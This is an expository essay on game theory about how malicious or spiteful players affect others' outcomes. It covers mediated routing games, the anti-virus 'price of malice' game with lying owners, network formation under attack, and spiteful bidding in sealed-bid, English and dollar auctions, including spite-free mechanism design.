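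A road is slowest when the mediator has sent many drivers there, so drivers who follow its advice meet more than the road's average delay. A driver who instead picked a route at random, in the mediator's average proportions, would meet only the average. Drivers would therefore do better to ignore the mediator, unless the delays never vary, in which case every plan it recommends is already an ordinary equilibrium. The lowest delay a mediator can achieve in that network is 1.5, while a malicious player can bring it down to 1.4.

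A mediator that can only give advice can't help Ruth, Carl and Dan either. If all three are selfish, none of them would follow advice to inspect, and without inspections none would follow advice to contribute. A more powerful mediator could solve their problem completely by acting for them. It would contribute on everyone's behalf if all three signed up, and do nothing for those who had signed up if anyone stayed out. If the other two sign up, a player earns 3 by signing up and at most 0 by staying out.

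Such mediators can reach the best total outcome in any symmetric game, according to a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz reported by Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games*. In one of the paper's examples, each of several jobs prefers the same machine whatever the others do, and the machine is slow only when all of them use it. With ten jobs, the total delay is 10 in the only equilibrium. A mediator that moves one job, chosen at random, to a slower machine cuts the total to just over 1. When the players differ, a mediator cannot always reach the best outcome. With two jobs of unequal size and delays proportional to load, the best outcome it can sustain may have a social cost up to 1.21 times the optimum.

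Designers can also add delays deliberately, which is closest to what the malicious player does. *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* studies a designer who can only increase the delays on roads, and drivers actually experience the added delay. On two parallel roads where delay increases linearly with traffic, the best choice of increases lowers the price of anarchy from 4/3 to about 1.19.

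### How special are these examples?

In the inspection game and the road network, the others gain whether we compare the best equilibria or the worst. The selfish inspection game has one equilibrium, and at any θ above 1/4 all the equilibria give Carl and Dan the same total. In the road network, the equilibrium delay is unique without malice and also unique with a small share of it. Gairing's windfall of up to 5/2 disappears when we compare the best equilibria, because it comes only from removing a bad equilibrium.

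But both examples were built to show the effect, and nobody has measured how common it is. *Towards Network Games with Social Preferences (2010)* still listed the conditions that produce a windfall of malice as an open question.

The effect also occurs outside one-off games with a carefully aimed threat. *The Joker effect* (Arenas, Camacho and colleagues, 2011) studies a large population in which higher-earning strategies spread. Players meet in groups to produce a public good. Cooperators pay 1 to produce r, which they share with the defectors, who pay nothing. "Jokers" take no share, always earn 0 and do a fixed amount of damage, which falls equally on cooperators and defectors.

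In one case, groups have five members, r is 3 and each joker does 0.4 of damage. Defectors earn more than cooperators and replace them. With no cooperators left, defectors only suffer damage, so jokers, who earn 0, replace them. But a lone cooperator among four jokers earns 3 − 4 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.4, so cooperators come back and the cycle starts again, whereas without jokers they die out.

With these numbers, jokers have this effect only if they do some damage, but no more than 0.5 each. Jokers who do more take over the population permanently. Even within this range, cooperators are common only for short spells. The result concerns how often people cooperate, not what they earn on average over the cycle.

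Laboratory experiments have found something similar. In *Voluntary Participation and Spite in Public Good Provision Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and Yamato (1999) report that Japanese subjects acted more spitefully than American ones in early rounds and ended up contributing more efficiently. In a later experiment, *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues found that free riding declined over time and attributed this to spite rather than kindness.

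In a related experiment, D'Orsogna, Kendall and colleagues (*Criminal Defectors Lead to the Emergence of Cooperation*, 2013) ran 16 sessions of a game in which one player could steal from another, and the victim could report the theft at the risk of retaliation. A report was more likely to succeed when more people were willing to report. When subjects could choose to be "informants", who steal but also report thieves, the sessions settled at low crime. When the experimenters removed that option, crime took over, even in a session where at one point 72% of the subjects neither stole nor let thefts go unreported. The informants stole for gain, not out of spite, and the others benefited from their willingness to report.

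## Does it matter what the others know?

In a Nash equilibrium, every player has correct beliefs about what the others do, or at least about the probabilities of their actions. A malicious player can do extra harm by lying, if the others believe her. Moscibroda and colleagues study this in their anti-virus game, both when the selfish players suspect nothing and when they know how many liars there are and assume the worst.

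### The game without liars

As before, the computers form a grid and protection costs 1. A virus starts at a random computer, spreads between unprotected neighbours and costs each infected owner L. An unprotected owner whose cluster contains k of the n computers loses L with probability k/n, so the expected loss is Lk/n. This equals the price of protection when k = n/L.

In equilibrium, therefore, no unprotected cluster has more than n/L computers, and every protected computer would be in a cluster of at least n/L if its owner gave up protection.

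On a 100 by 100 grid with L = 100, the threshold is 100. In one equilibrium, the owners in every second column buy protection. Each unprotected column is a cluster of exactly 100, so its owners expect to lose 1 each. The protected owners also pay 1 each, so the total cost is 10,000. No equilibrium costs more, because any owner can limit his cost to 1 by buying protection.

A planner would leave compact blocks unprotected, as in the mediator's good plan, and could reduce the total to about 4,500. In general, blocks that are w computers wide need about 2/w protected computers for every computer on the grid, and each unprotected owner expects to lose Lw²/n. The total of protection and expected losses is smallest when w³ = n/L, where it is about 3n^(2/3)L^(1/3). Since the total can reach n in an equilibrium, the price of anarchy grows like (n/L)^(1/3). Moscibroda and colleagues prove bounds of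 this order, with s, the number of selfish players, in place of n.

### Liars nobody suspects

Now b of the owners are malicious. They claim to have protected their computers but haven't, and the others believe them. In the equilibrium with alternating columns, suppose ten liars occupy ten neighbouring "protected" columns, one in each. Each liar leaves a gap through which the virus can pass, so eleven unprotected columns and the ten liars form one cluster of 1,110 computers. The other owners' costs are

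- 4,990 for the owners who really bought protection;
- 12,210 for the 1,100 owners in the merged columns, who expect to lose 100 × 0.111 = 11.1 each;
- 3,900 for the owners in the remaining unprotected columns.

The total is 21,100, more than twice what it was without liars. With b liars placed this way, for b up to 49, the total is n + b(b + 1)n/L + b².

| Liars | Others' total cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
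| 1 | 10,201 |
| 10 | 21,100 |
| 20 | 52,400 |
| 49 | 257,401 |

The cost grows with the square of b because each extra liar makes the big cluster more likely to catch the virus and raises the cost if it does. Ten liars who each joined a separate pair of columns would raise the total only to about 12,000.

With 49 liars, all the unprotected columns form a single cluster, and the total is 26 times what it was without them. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that the cost is of order s + b²n/L up to this point and that the price of malice then reaches order L. They put the total at sL or more, as if every unprotected owner were certain to lose L. But in their example half the owners have bought protection and the virus starts at a protected computer about half the time, so the true figure is about sL/4, which has the same order of growth.

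Each victim in the merged columns expects to lose 11.1, though protection costing 1 would have prevented this. Protection works whatever the neighbours do, so an owner who knows where the liars are, or just the true odds, never expects to lose more than 1. Even without malice, the worst equilibrium on this grid costs 1 per owner. Liars can therefore raise the worst-case cost here only if the others are mistaken about them, although the liars may still rule out some equilibria with lower costs.

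### Owners who fear the worst

In the second version, the selfish owners know how many liars there are but not where they are. Each owner acts as if the liars were in the positions that would be worst for him. Moscibroda and colleagues call these owners "highly risk averse", but they are cautious only about the liars' positions. They still average their costs over the virus's random starting point.

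With ten liars on the 100 by 100 grid, an owner in an unprotected column fears a cost of 11.1 and buys protection, so the equilibrium with alternating columns disappears. It would also disappear if owners thought the ten liars were scattered at random over the protected columns, because an owner in an unprotected column would then expect to lose about 1.4. If there are n/L liars or more, every cautious owner buys protection, because the liars alone could form a cluster around him large enough to make protection worthwhile.

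Caution limits the damage because a cautious owner stays unprotected only if his expected cost is at most 1 even in the worst case, so his true expected cost is also at most 1. With ten liars, the total cost to the 9,990 selfish owners is at most 9,990 if they are cautious, compared with 21,100 if they are unaware.

Moscibroda and colleagues suggest that fear may even leave the owners better off than they would be without liars. Their construction fits a grid of 104 rows and 100 columns with L = 100 and four liars, where the threshold is 104. Owners protect every second column and four computers in each remaining column, splitting its unprotected computers into five groups of 20. An unprotected owner fears that the four protected computers in his column are all liars, which would create a cluster of 5 × 20 + 4 = 104 and cost him exactly 1, so he is just willing to stay unprotected. A protected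 owner who gave up protection would fear a cluster of at least 105, so he keeps it.

All 5,000 unprotected owners allow for a cost of 1, but four liars can open up only one column, so at most 100 of those owners can actually face that cost. The total is at most about 6,440, whereas alternating columns without liars would cost 10,400.

This is only one of the cautious equilibria, but the price of malice compares the worst ones. Suppose the owners leave 100 computers unprotected in the middle of each of columns 3, 9, 15, ..., 99, and protect all the rest. Four liars can't bridge the five protected columns between two unprotected ones. They can at most enlarge one cluster from 100 to 104, so the unprotected owners are again just willing to take the risk. Every protected owner is close enough to an unprotected column to fear a cluster of 105 if he gave up protection. This is therefore also an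 equilibrium, and it costs at least 10,330, so in the worst case fear saves the owners less than 1%.

### Is the "fear factor" real?

Moscibroda and colleagues (2006) prove that the price of malice among cautious owners is at least √π/48, or about 0.037. The fear factor, which is the inverse, is therefore at most 48/√π, or about 27. They conclude that the price of malice "can potentially be less than 1", but they do not prove that fear ever helps, which would require an upper bound below 1.

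Later statements are less careful. In his talk *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, Schmid (2007) presents the same lower bound under the heading that malicious players can improve social welfare. The abstract of the journal version, *The Price of Malice* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2009), makes the same claim for highly risk-averse players. *SoK* (2019), a survey of game theory for cryptocurrencies, calls the virus game an example where the fear factor can be observed.

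The ceiling of 27 is also much too high, because it multiplies three loose estimates:

- The paper pins down the optimal cost only to within a factor of about 6.8.
- It allows a selfish equilibrium to cost 2 per owner, although none costs more than 1.
- It assumes only that the worst cautious equilibrium costs at least 1/2 per owner.

Comparing equilibria on the same grid removes the first factor, because both sides then have the same optimum. *Dynamics and Cooperation* (Schmid, 2008) does this by defining the price of malice separately for each network. This definition also avoids the objection that the two worst cases may come from different games. Without the first two factors, the ceiling is about 2.

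Moscibroda and colleagues expect that fear would give owners less reason to cooperate if they knew roughly where the liars were or how they were distributed. Schmid's talk lists beliefs other than extreme caution as an open question.

### Liars who keep changing their minds

Malicious players can also stop the others from ever reaching a stable state. In a model by Moscibroda and colleagues, malicious players repeatedly announce that they have dropped or restored their protection, and the selfish owners believe and respond to every announcement.

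In a row of 100 computers with L = 10, the threshold is 10. It is an equilibrium for computers 1, 11, 21 and so on up to 91 to be protected, with nine unprotected ones after each. Suppose the owner of computer 11 announces that she has dropped her protection. Computers 2 to 20 then seem to form a cluster of 19, and each of their owners expects to lose 1.9. One of them, say the owner of computer 15, buys protection. She then announces that hers is back. Without protection, computer 15 would be in a cluster of only nine, with an expected loss of 0.9, so its owner drops his protection. This restores the original equilibrium, and she can repeat the cycle forever.

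One malicious owner can't keep every network from settling. If every computer is a neighbour of every other, the unprotected computers form a single cluster, and the others are content when its size is either n/L or one less. One malicious owner can change the size only by one by lying, so after at most one forced change the others can stay as they are. Two can change it by two, so they can always push it out of this range. Moscibroda and colleagues prove that two malicious owners can prevent any network from settling.

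These owners are unusually trusting, though, because they believe the announcement as firmly the hundredth time as the first. An owner who stopped believing it after a few reversals and kept his protection would pay 1 and leave the cycle.

### Networks with a hub

The bounds on cost hold for grids and similar regular networks, where no computer has more than a few neighbours. *Inoculation strategies for bounded degree graphs* studies the game without liars on other networks. If no computer has more than Δ neighbours, the price of anarchy is at most of order √(nΔ), and some networks reach this level. The extreme case is a star, in which every other computer connects only to a central hub, and the price of anarchy is of order n.

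A star is also far more vulnerable to a liar. With 10,000 computers and L = 100, protecting only the hub is an equilibrium with a total cost of about 101. If the hub's owner is lying and nobody suspects it, the virus infects every computer wherever it starts, and the other owners lose 999,900, the most they could lose. That is about 100 times the cost of the worst equilibrium without liars and almost 10,000 times the cost of the good one. On the grid, 49 liars together raised the cost by a factor of 26.

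Fear also leads to a high total cost on a star. If the owners know that there is one liar and fear the worst, each worries that the liar is the hub. In equilibrium, all but about 99 of them buy protection, at a total cost of about 9,900. If the liar is one of the outer computers, protecting the hub would have given nearly the same safety for 101.

These results also depend on how the virus spreads. In another version of the game, the virus starts at two computers and spreads only to those with at least two infected neighbours. The price of anarchy on a star is then bounded by a constant. A lying hub would not harm the outer computers, since each has only one neighbour and can be infected only if the virus starts there.

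Fear of malicious players can even reduce protection when owners value their connections as well as their safety. *Individual Security and Network Design with Malicious Nodes* (Janus, Skomra and Dziubiński, 2018) studies a game in which some computers' protection is fake, an attacker knows which ones, and everyone else plans for the worst. Under one of its payoff rules, an owner who survives the attack gets 1 for each computer still connected to his, including his own. Suppose protection costs 5 and all his neighbours' protection might be fake. If it is, he survives alone and gets 1 − 5 = −4, which is worse than the 0 he gets if he has no protection and the attack destroys his computer. So he may not buy protection.

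Janus and colleagues show that a designer who chooses the network in advance can largely solve this problem. When there are enough computers, she can build a generalised star around a protected core. If the value of a connected group rises fast enough with its size, the owners' choices then bring total welfare close to the best the designer could achieve by assigning protection herself.

### Owners who only see their neighbours

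Even the cautious owners know enough to work out how large a cluster might become anywhere on the grid. *The Evolutionary Price of Anarchy* (Chatterjee, Schmid and Schmid, 2019) replaces them with owners who have no memory and see only how their neighbours fare. After each round, an owner may copy a neighbour's choice, and is more likely to do so if the neighbour did better. Occasionally, an owner switches at random.

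Chatterjee and colleagues calculate how often each pattern of protection occurs in the long run. The most common patterns are not always Nash equilibria, and the ratio of average cost to the optimal cost can be well above the price of anarchy. When random switches become very rare, the population spends almost all its time with either everyone or no one protected. Their model has no liars, so it doesn't directly show the effects of malice. But it casts doubt on the assumption in the calculations above that owners who don't yet know about any liars have already reached an equilibrium such as the alternating columns.

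### When the victims build the network

In the games so far, the network is fixed and the selfish players decide only whether to protect themselves. In a model by Goyal, Jabbari and colleagues, they also build the network. Each agent can buy links to others and can buy immunity. An attacker then picks a target, and the attack destroys it along with every vulnerable agent connected to it through other vulnerable agents. Each survivor earns 1 for every agent she can still reach, including herself, minus what she spent. With n agents, their total payoff can't exceed n².

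*Optimal Welfare in Noncooperative Network Formation under Attack* (Doubez, Lenzner and Wunderlich, 2025) compares an attacker that strikes at random, one that destroys as many agents as possible, and one that picks the target whose loss leaves the lowest total welfare. Against all three, welfare in equilibrium with n agents is n² minus a term of order n, which is about what the agents would get with no attacker. The result covers only equilibria with at least one link and one immune agent. If links cost more than 1, an empty network is also an equilibrium, with welfare only of order n.

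Doubez and colleagues then design an attacker who does far more damage than the one who tries to do the most. Links and immunity both cost 6. In the equilibrium they construct, nine agents form a connected group with eight links and one immune member, and everyone else is isolated. The attacker destroys one isolated agent. Total welfare is

(n − 10) + 81 − 48 − 6 = n + 17.

With 1,000 agents, this is 1,017. A star centered on one immune agent would have a value of about 992,000 after losing one outer agent to the attack.

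An isolated agent who bought a link to the group of nine could reach ten agents for a price of 6, and would gain if the attacker still struck elsewhere. For the equilibrium to hold, a new link must therefore draw the attack towards her or her connection. This threat keeps the agents apart, and the attacker has to destroy only one of them.

The attacker who minimises welfare can't make this threat, because he always picks the most harmful target in the network the agents have built. He favours large groups, which contribute most to welfare, so this doesn't keep the agents apart in the same way. Like Ruth in the inspection game, he would do more harm if he could commit to a plan in advance. The designed attacker's rule works like such a commitment, but only because the agents know the rule when they decide which links to buy.

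## What does spite do in auctions?

A losing bidder can still hurt the winner by raising the price he pays. How easily she can do this depends on the auction's rules. In a first-price sealed-bid auction, everyone submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays his own bid. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder also wins but pays the second-highest bid.

A selfish bidder in a second-price auction can't do better than to bid her value, which is what the item is worth to her. Suppose her value is 60. If she bids 70, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70, and then she wins but pays more than 60. If she bids 50, the result changes only when the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60, and then she loses an item she could have bought for less than 60. This holds whatever the others bid and whatever their motives.

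In a second-price auction, a spiteful bidder who values the item at 60 has a reason to bid 70. If her only rival bids more than 70, he pays 70 instead of 60. But if he bids between 60 and 70, she wins at a loss.

### One spiteful bidder

Ruth has spite rate θ and Carl is selfish. Each knows only their own value, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Carl bids his value, w. Ruth's value is v and she bids b. If w is below b, she wins and earns v − w. If w is above b, Carl wins and earns w − b. Averaging over w, her expected utility is

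vb − b²/2 − θ(1 − b)²/2.

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives v − b + θ(1 − b) = 0, so

b = (v + θ)/(1 + θ).

At θ = 1, Ruth bids halfway between her value and 1, the highest possible value. Morgan and colleagues, whose α equals θ, open with this case. Ruth overbids most when her value is low, because Carl will then probably outbid her and pay her bid. When her value is 1, she can't affect his price, so she bids 1.

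For a given bid b by Ruth, Carl's surplus (his value minus the price if he wins, and zero otherwise) averages (1 − b)²/2. Since 1 − b = (1 − v)/(1 + θ), his average surplus over v is 1/[6(1 + θ)²]. Ruth's surplus averages 1/6 − θ²/[6(1 + θ)²].

| θ | Carl's surplus | Ruth's surplus | Seller's revenue | Total surplus | Damage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.667 | – |
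| 1/2 | 0.074 | 0.148 | 0.426 | 0.648 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.042 | 0.125 | 0.458 | 0.625 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.073 | 0.490 | 0.573 | 1.67 |
| no limit | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 |

At θ = 1, Carl's surplus falls from 1/6 to 1/24 and Ruth's from 1/6 to 1/8. Revenue rises from 1/3 to 11/24, and total surplus falls from 2/3 to 5/8.

The seller gains exactly what Carl loses. When Carl still wins, he pays the seller a higher price. When Ruth wins although Carl values the item more, the seller receives w instead of v, Carl misses a surplus of w − v, and Ruth overpays by w − v. The seller's gain and Carl's loss cancel, so total surplus falls by the amount Ruth loses. At θ = 1, Ruth wins an item that Carl values more a quarter of the time.

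The damage ratio is 1 + 2/θ. It is very high when spite is mild, because a small overbid often raises Carl's price but almost never makes Ruth win at a loss. The price of spite, which is Carl's surplus without her spite divided by his surplus with it, is (1 + θ)². At θ = 1 it is 4, compared with 1.78 for the two firms that compete on quantity.

The spiteful firm can profit when its rival backs down, but Ruth can't, because Carl bids his value even if he knows about her spite. Overbidding gives her only the satisfaction of his loss.

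### Both bidders spiteful

If both bidders have spite rate θ, each has to allow for the other's overbidding. In the second-price auction, suppose Carl bids 1 − r(1 − w), a straight line that reaches 1 when his value is 1. Ruth considers bidding as if her value were slightly above v. This has two effects:

- She wins when Carl's value is almost exactly v. Writing β for her bid at v, this changes her own surplus by v − β and takes away Carl's surplus of v − β, which together are worth (1 + θ)(v − β) to her.
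- Carl wins with probability 1 − v, and his price goes up at the rate r. This is worth θr(1 − v) to her.

In equilibrium the two effects cancel. Since v − β = −(1 − r)(1 − v), this requires (1 + θ)(1 − r) = θr, so r = (1 + θ)/(1 + 2θ) and each bids

[(1 + θ)v + θ]/(1 + 2θ).

In the first-price auction, suppose Carl bids rw. If Ruth bids slightly more, she again wins when his value is almost exactly v, which is worth (1 + θ)(v − rv). She also pays more when she would have won anyway, which costs her rv. Setting the two equal gives r = (1 + θ)/(2 + θ), so each bids

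(1 + θ)v/(2 + θ).

With Brandt and colleagues' spite coefficient α, where θ = α/(1 − α), the bids that Morgan and colleagues derive simplify to (v + α)/(1 + α) in the second-price auction and v/(2 − α) in the first-price auction.

| θ | α | First-price bid | First-price revenue | Second-price bid | Second-price revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5v | 0.333 | v | 0.333 |
| 1/9 | 0.1 | 0.526v | 0.351 | 0.091 + 0.909v | 0.394 |
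| 1 | 0.5 | 0.667v | 0.444 | 0.333 + 0.667v | 0.556 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 0.909v | 0.606 | 0.474 + 0.526v | 0.649 |
| no limit | 1 | v | 0.667 | 0.5 + 0.5v | 0.667 |

Spite causes no loss of efficiency here. Both bidders follow the same rule and bid more when their value is higher, so the bidder with the higher value always wins and total surplus stays at 2/3. Spite only moves money from the bidders to the seller. At θ = 1, each bidder earns 1/9 in the first-price auction and 1/18 in the second-price auction, compared with 1/6 in either auction without spite.

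When bidders are spiteful, the second-price auction brings in more than the first-price auction because a higher bid does more harm there. In a first-price auction, a bidder can hurt a rival only by taking the item from him, but in a second-price auction she can also make him pay more when he wins. Morgan and colleagues prove that the second-price auction earns more for any distribution of values, any number of bidders and any α in their formula with 0 < α ≤ 1. Brandt and colleagues find that revenue is equal only if all bidders are selfish or all are purely malicious. With two bidders, the revenue gap is θ/[(2 + θ)(1 + 2θ)], which is largest at θ = 1.

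Both papers find that the second-price bid doesn't depend on the number of bidders. Ruth's bid affects the outcome only if at most one rival bids more than she does, and in that case she is in effect bidding against a single rival. But spite adds less to revenue when there are more bidders, because competition has already pushed the price close to the highest value. With ten bidders, a spite rate of 1 raises second-price revenue from 0.82 to 0.88.

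Carl's best response to Ruth's spite may be to become spiteful too. If Ruth has θ = 1, Carl's surplus is 1/24 when he is selfish and 1/18 when he also has θ = 1 and she knows it. Ruth then lowers her bid from (1 + v)/2 to (1 + 2v)/3, because winning against an overbidder is expensive. If Ruth is selfish, however, turning spiteful lowers Carl's surplus from 1/6 to 1/8.

In an English auction the price rises until only one bidder is left. Morgan and colleagues find an equilibrium in which bidders drop out at their true values as long as at least three remain, since a bidder who leaves then doesn't set the final price. The last two stay in until the price reaches what they would bid in a second-price auction. The revenue is therefore the same as in the second-price auction, although most bidders never overbid.

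A seller auctioning several identical items can charge the winners either the lowest winning bid or the highest losing bid. In *Outperforming the Competition in Multi-Unit Sealed Bid Auctions*, Vetsikas and Jennings (2007) find that the rule that earns the seller more depends on how spiteful the bidders are.

### Spite or caution?

Spite and risk aversion both raise bids in a first-price auction, so high bids alone aren't evidence of spite. A risk-averse bidder bids more because she prefers a smaller but more certain profit. Morgan and colleagues prove that if bidders value a profit of t at t^ρ, with ρ = 1/(1 + θ), they bid exactly like spiteful bidders with spite rate θ, for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. A spite rate of 1 corresponds to ρ = 1/2. Holt and Sherman found that subjects in a two-bidder experiment bid about 0.667 times their value, which fits both explanations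 equally well.

Second-price auctions can separate spite from risk aversion as explanations for overbidding, because spite gives bidders a reason to bid above their value there and risk aversion does not. A third explanation is that people enjoy winning. If winning is worth a fixed amount to them, they should overbid by the same amount at every value. Spiteful bidders, by contrast, overbid more at high values in a first-price auction and more at low values in a second-price auction.

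### When one bidder is more spiteful than the other

Sharma and Sandholm study two bidders with different spite rates. They find that Ruth uses the equal-spite formulas but replaces her own rate θ with an "expressed" rate,

θ(1 − φ)/(1 − θ),

where φ is Carl's spite rate. If Ruth's rate is 1/2 and Carl is selfish, her expressed rate is 1. Her second-price bid is then (1 + 2v)/3, the same as if both had a rate of 1. She can afford to overbid this much because a selfish Carl doesn't overbid, so winning by accident costs her less.

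For a selfish Carl, the second-price formula gives the same bid as the calculation above. The formula also supports their finding that when bidders are unequally spiteful, the one who values the item less can win it. Their other main finding, that first-price auctions earn more than second-price auctions when spite rates differ a lot, is less secure. They report, for example, revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price auction at rates of 0.9 and 0.1.

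The bids used for the first-price figure are not an equilibrium. If Ruth has θ = 1 and Carl is selfish, the formulas give a bid of v for Ruth and w/2 for Carl. Carl therefore never bids more than 1/2, yet Ruth bids 0.9 when her value is 0.9, though she could win for certain by bidding just over 1/2.

The second-price bids are also not an equilibrium when both bidders are spiteful to different degrees. With spite levels of 0.9 and 0.1, the more spiteful bidder never bids below 0.47. The other is supposed to bid 0.21 when her value is 0.2, but she could bid 0.46 and raise her rival's price with no risk of winning. The revenue formula also gives 1/2 for the example with θ = 1 and a selfish Carl, but the correct figure is 11/24. It is therefore still unsettled which auction earns more under unequal spite.

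### When bidders know each other's values

If the bidders know each other's values, even slight spite can take most of the winner's surplus. In an example from Sharma and Sandholm, one bidder has a value of 5, the other has a value of 10, and both have a spite rate of 0.1. Call them Ruth and Carl. At a price p, Carl prefers winning to losing if

10 − p > −0.1 × (5 − p),

which holds up to about 9.55. Ruth prefers winning only up to about 5.45.

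In an English auction, Ruth can stay in until the price is close to 9.55, because she knows Carl won't drop out before then. Carl then wins with a surplus of about 0.45, instead of the 5 he would get if both were selfish. In a Dutch auction, where the price falls until someone accepts it, Carl waits until about 5.45, just before Ruth would buy.

With spiteful bidders, any price between 5.45 and 9.55 is possible in equilibrium in a sealed-bid auction, which Sharma and Sandholm describe as a "bargaining problem". The problem also exists without spite, since selfish bidders who know each other's values can end up at any price from 5 to 10 in a first-price auction.

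In *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model*, Chen and Micali (2016) narrow down the possible bids in the second-price auction by ruling out any bid that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse. This rules out any bid below 9.55 for Carl. Once Ruth knows this, she can safely bid up to 9.55, so lower bids are ruled out for her too. The resulting price of 9.55 approaches 10 as the spite rate shrinks towards zero, but at exactly zero the price is 5. Carl's bid of 9.55 is below his value. This fits *Spite and reciprocity in auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2011), which finds that the higher-value bidder underbids in response to the other's spiteful overbidding.

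Brandt and colleagues find that revealing the bidders' values lowers revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price auctions. At θ = 1, the range of equilibrium prices with revealed values shrinks to a single price halfway between the two values. With values uniform from 0 to 1, average revenue is then 1/2, compared with 5/9 in the second-price auction and 4/9 in the first-price auction when values are private. At θ = 0.1, the effect on second-price revenue depends on which equilibrium the bidders reach, because average revenue is 0.39 with private values and anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64 with revealed ones.

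With three or more bidders, spite can also lead someone to bid too little. Suppose Ruth's value is 10, her spite rate is 1, and Dan, whose value is 2, has bid 7. She could win and earn 3, but she would rather bid just under 7 so that Dan wins at a loss of almost 5. Chen and Micali show that because of such underbidding, the second-price auction can guarantee only about half the second-highest value in the worst case. This requires Ruth to expect low-value rivals to bid far above their values.

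### The dollar auction

In most auctions the loser pays nothing, which limits the harm a spiteful bidder can do. In the dollar auction, which Shubik proposed in 1971, two bidders take turns raising their bids for a dollar, and both pay their final bids. Each raise can look sensible because it costs less than the dollar it might win, but people in experiments often pay far more than a dollar.

O'Neill showed in 1986 that selfish bidders with limited, known budgets shouldn't escalate. In an example from *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction*, two bidders each have $2.50 and bid in steps of five cents. The first bidder offers $0.60 and the other quits. If the other made a small raise instead, the first bidder could jump to $1.55, paying another 95 cents to win a dollar. After another small raise, he could do the same by going from $1.55 to $2.50, which the other can't beat.

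Now suppose Carl opens with $0.60 without suspecting that Ruth is spiteful.

| What Ruth does | Carl's payoff | Ruth's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Quits | +$0.40 | $0 |
| Jumps to $1.55, and Carl quits | −$0.60 | −$0.55 |
| Bids $0.65, Carl jumps to $1.55, and she bids $2.50 | −$1.55 | −$1.50 |

Jumping to $1.55 costs Ruth 55 cents and costs Carl a dollar, so she does it if θ is above 0.55. Drawing him into further bidding costs each of them another 95 cents, so she does that only if θ is above 1. Either way, she wins the dollar. If she has the first move, she takes the 40-cent profit unless θ is above about 1.23, in which case she lets Carl open.

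A purely malicious bidder can do more harm with slightly less money than her victim than with slightly more. If Ruth has a little more money than Carl, he opens with $0.95, she bids $1, and he quits, losing 95 cents. If she has $2.45 and Carl has $2.50, he knows he can always outbid her, so he keeps answering her small raises until he pays $2.50 for the dollar and loses $1.50.

Carl loses money because he doesn't know that Ruth is spiteful. *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players* (Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, 2017) assumes that both players know each other's spite rates. If Carl is selfish and Ruth's rate θ is 1 or more, he never bids against her, so she wins the dollar for five cents. Her 95-cent gain is more than twice what a selfish opener makes. But if both have rates of at least 1, one ends up paying $2.50 and the other $1.50, so each loses $1.50.

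Spite is only one possible reason for the escalation in experiments. Leininger found equilibria in which selfish bidders randomise and escalate, and Demange found that uncertainty about the opponent's strength can also lead to escalation.

### Sellers who exploit spite

A seller who knows that bidders are spiteful can earn more than in an ordinary auction. In *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, Tang and Sandholm (2012) derive the auction that maximises revenue, generalising Myerson's result for selfish bidders. In their auction, bidders pay even if the seller keeps the item, and when one of them wins it, the seller sometimes pays the losers.

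Chen and Micali give an extreme example of a spiteful bidder who pays and gets nothing. The seller wants to raise at least $100 and knows only that Ruth's spite rate towards Carl is at least some positive number, say 1/2. The seller asks Ruth and Carl whether they want to take part. If Carl takes part and Ruth doesn't, he receives $204. If both take part, Ruth pays $101 and Carl receives 50 cents. At a spite rate of 1/2, staying out hurts Ruth as much as losing $102, while taking part hurts her as much as losing $101.25. So she takes part and pays, and nobody gets the item.

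The same trick works for any amount, but this reflects the θ formula more than how real bidders behave. The example assumes that Ruth's spite stays in proportion however large the sums become, and Levine warned that the linear form is unsuitable for large stakes. Ruth also has to believe that the seller would really pay Carl $204.

### Auctions that spite can't affect

A regulator may want to prevent spite rather than profit from it. Aradhye and colleagues cite auctions of radio spectrum for mobile networks. In Israel's 2020 auction, the Cellcom group paid 30% more than the Pelephone group for a worse set of frequencies. Its chief executive wrote, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". In Switzerland's 2012 auction, Sunrise paid 34% more than Swisscom for a worse package. Such gaps don't prove spite, since rivals who really want the same frequencies can also drive up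 the price.

In some spectrum auctions, however, companies can harm their rivals at no cost to themselves. In a combinatorial clock auction, companies bid for packages of licences while prices rise, then submit a final round of sealed bids. If the first stage has allocated all the licences, a company can make a final bid that guarantees its own package. Its further bids can't win and only raise what the others pay.

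Aradhye and colleagues argue that shareholders wouldn't accept a loss just to impose a larger one on a competitor. They therefore look for rules that stop bidders who harm others only when doing so doesn't lower their own payoff. In a "spite-free" Nash equilibrium, no player can change her bid in a way that raises her own payoff, or that keeps it the same while lowering someone else's and raising nobody's. A mechanism, meaning a rule that turns bids into a winner and payments, is spite-free incentive compatible if honest bidding is such an equilibrium for every possible combination of values. They also require that an honest bidder never lose money.

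The second-price auction fails the test because the test assumes that bidders know each other's bids, and a loser who knows the winning bid can push up the winner's price without paying anything herself. The first-price auction also fails, because bidders usually bid less than their values, so a loser who learns the winning bid may wish she had bid more and won.

Only threshold mechanisms pass. The seller fixes the order of the bidders and a price for each in advance, then offers each the item in turn until someone buys. No bidder can change another's price. Ruth can keep the item from those behind her only by buying it herself, and she loses money if it is worth less to her than her price.

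If a seller who wants this protection must also treat all bidders alike, the only possible mechanism is one that never sells, because any fixed order favours someone. The same is true if the item, when sold, must go to a highest bidder, because a bidder early in the order may buy it even though someone later values it more.

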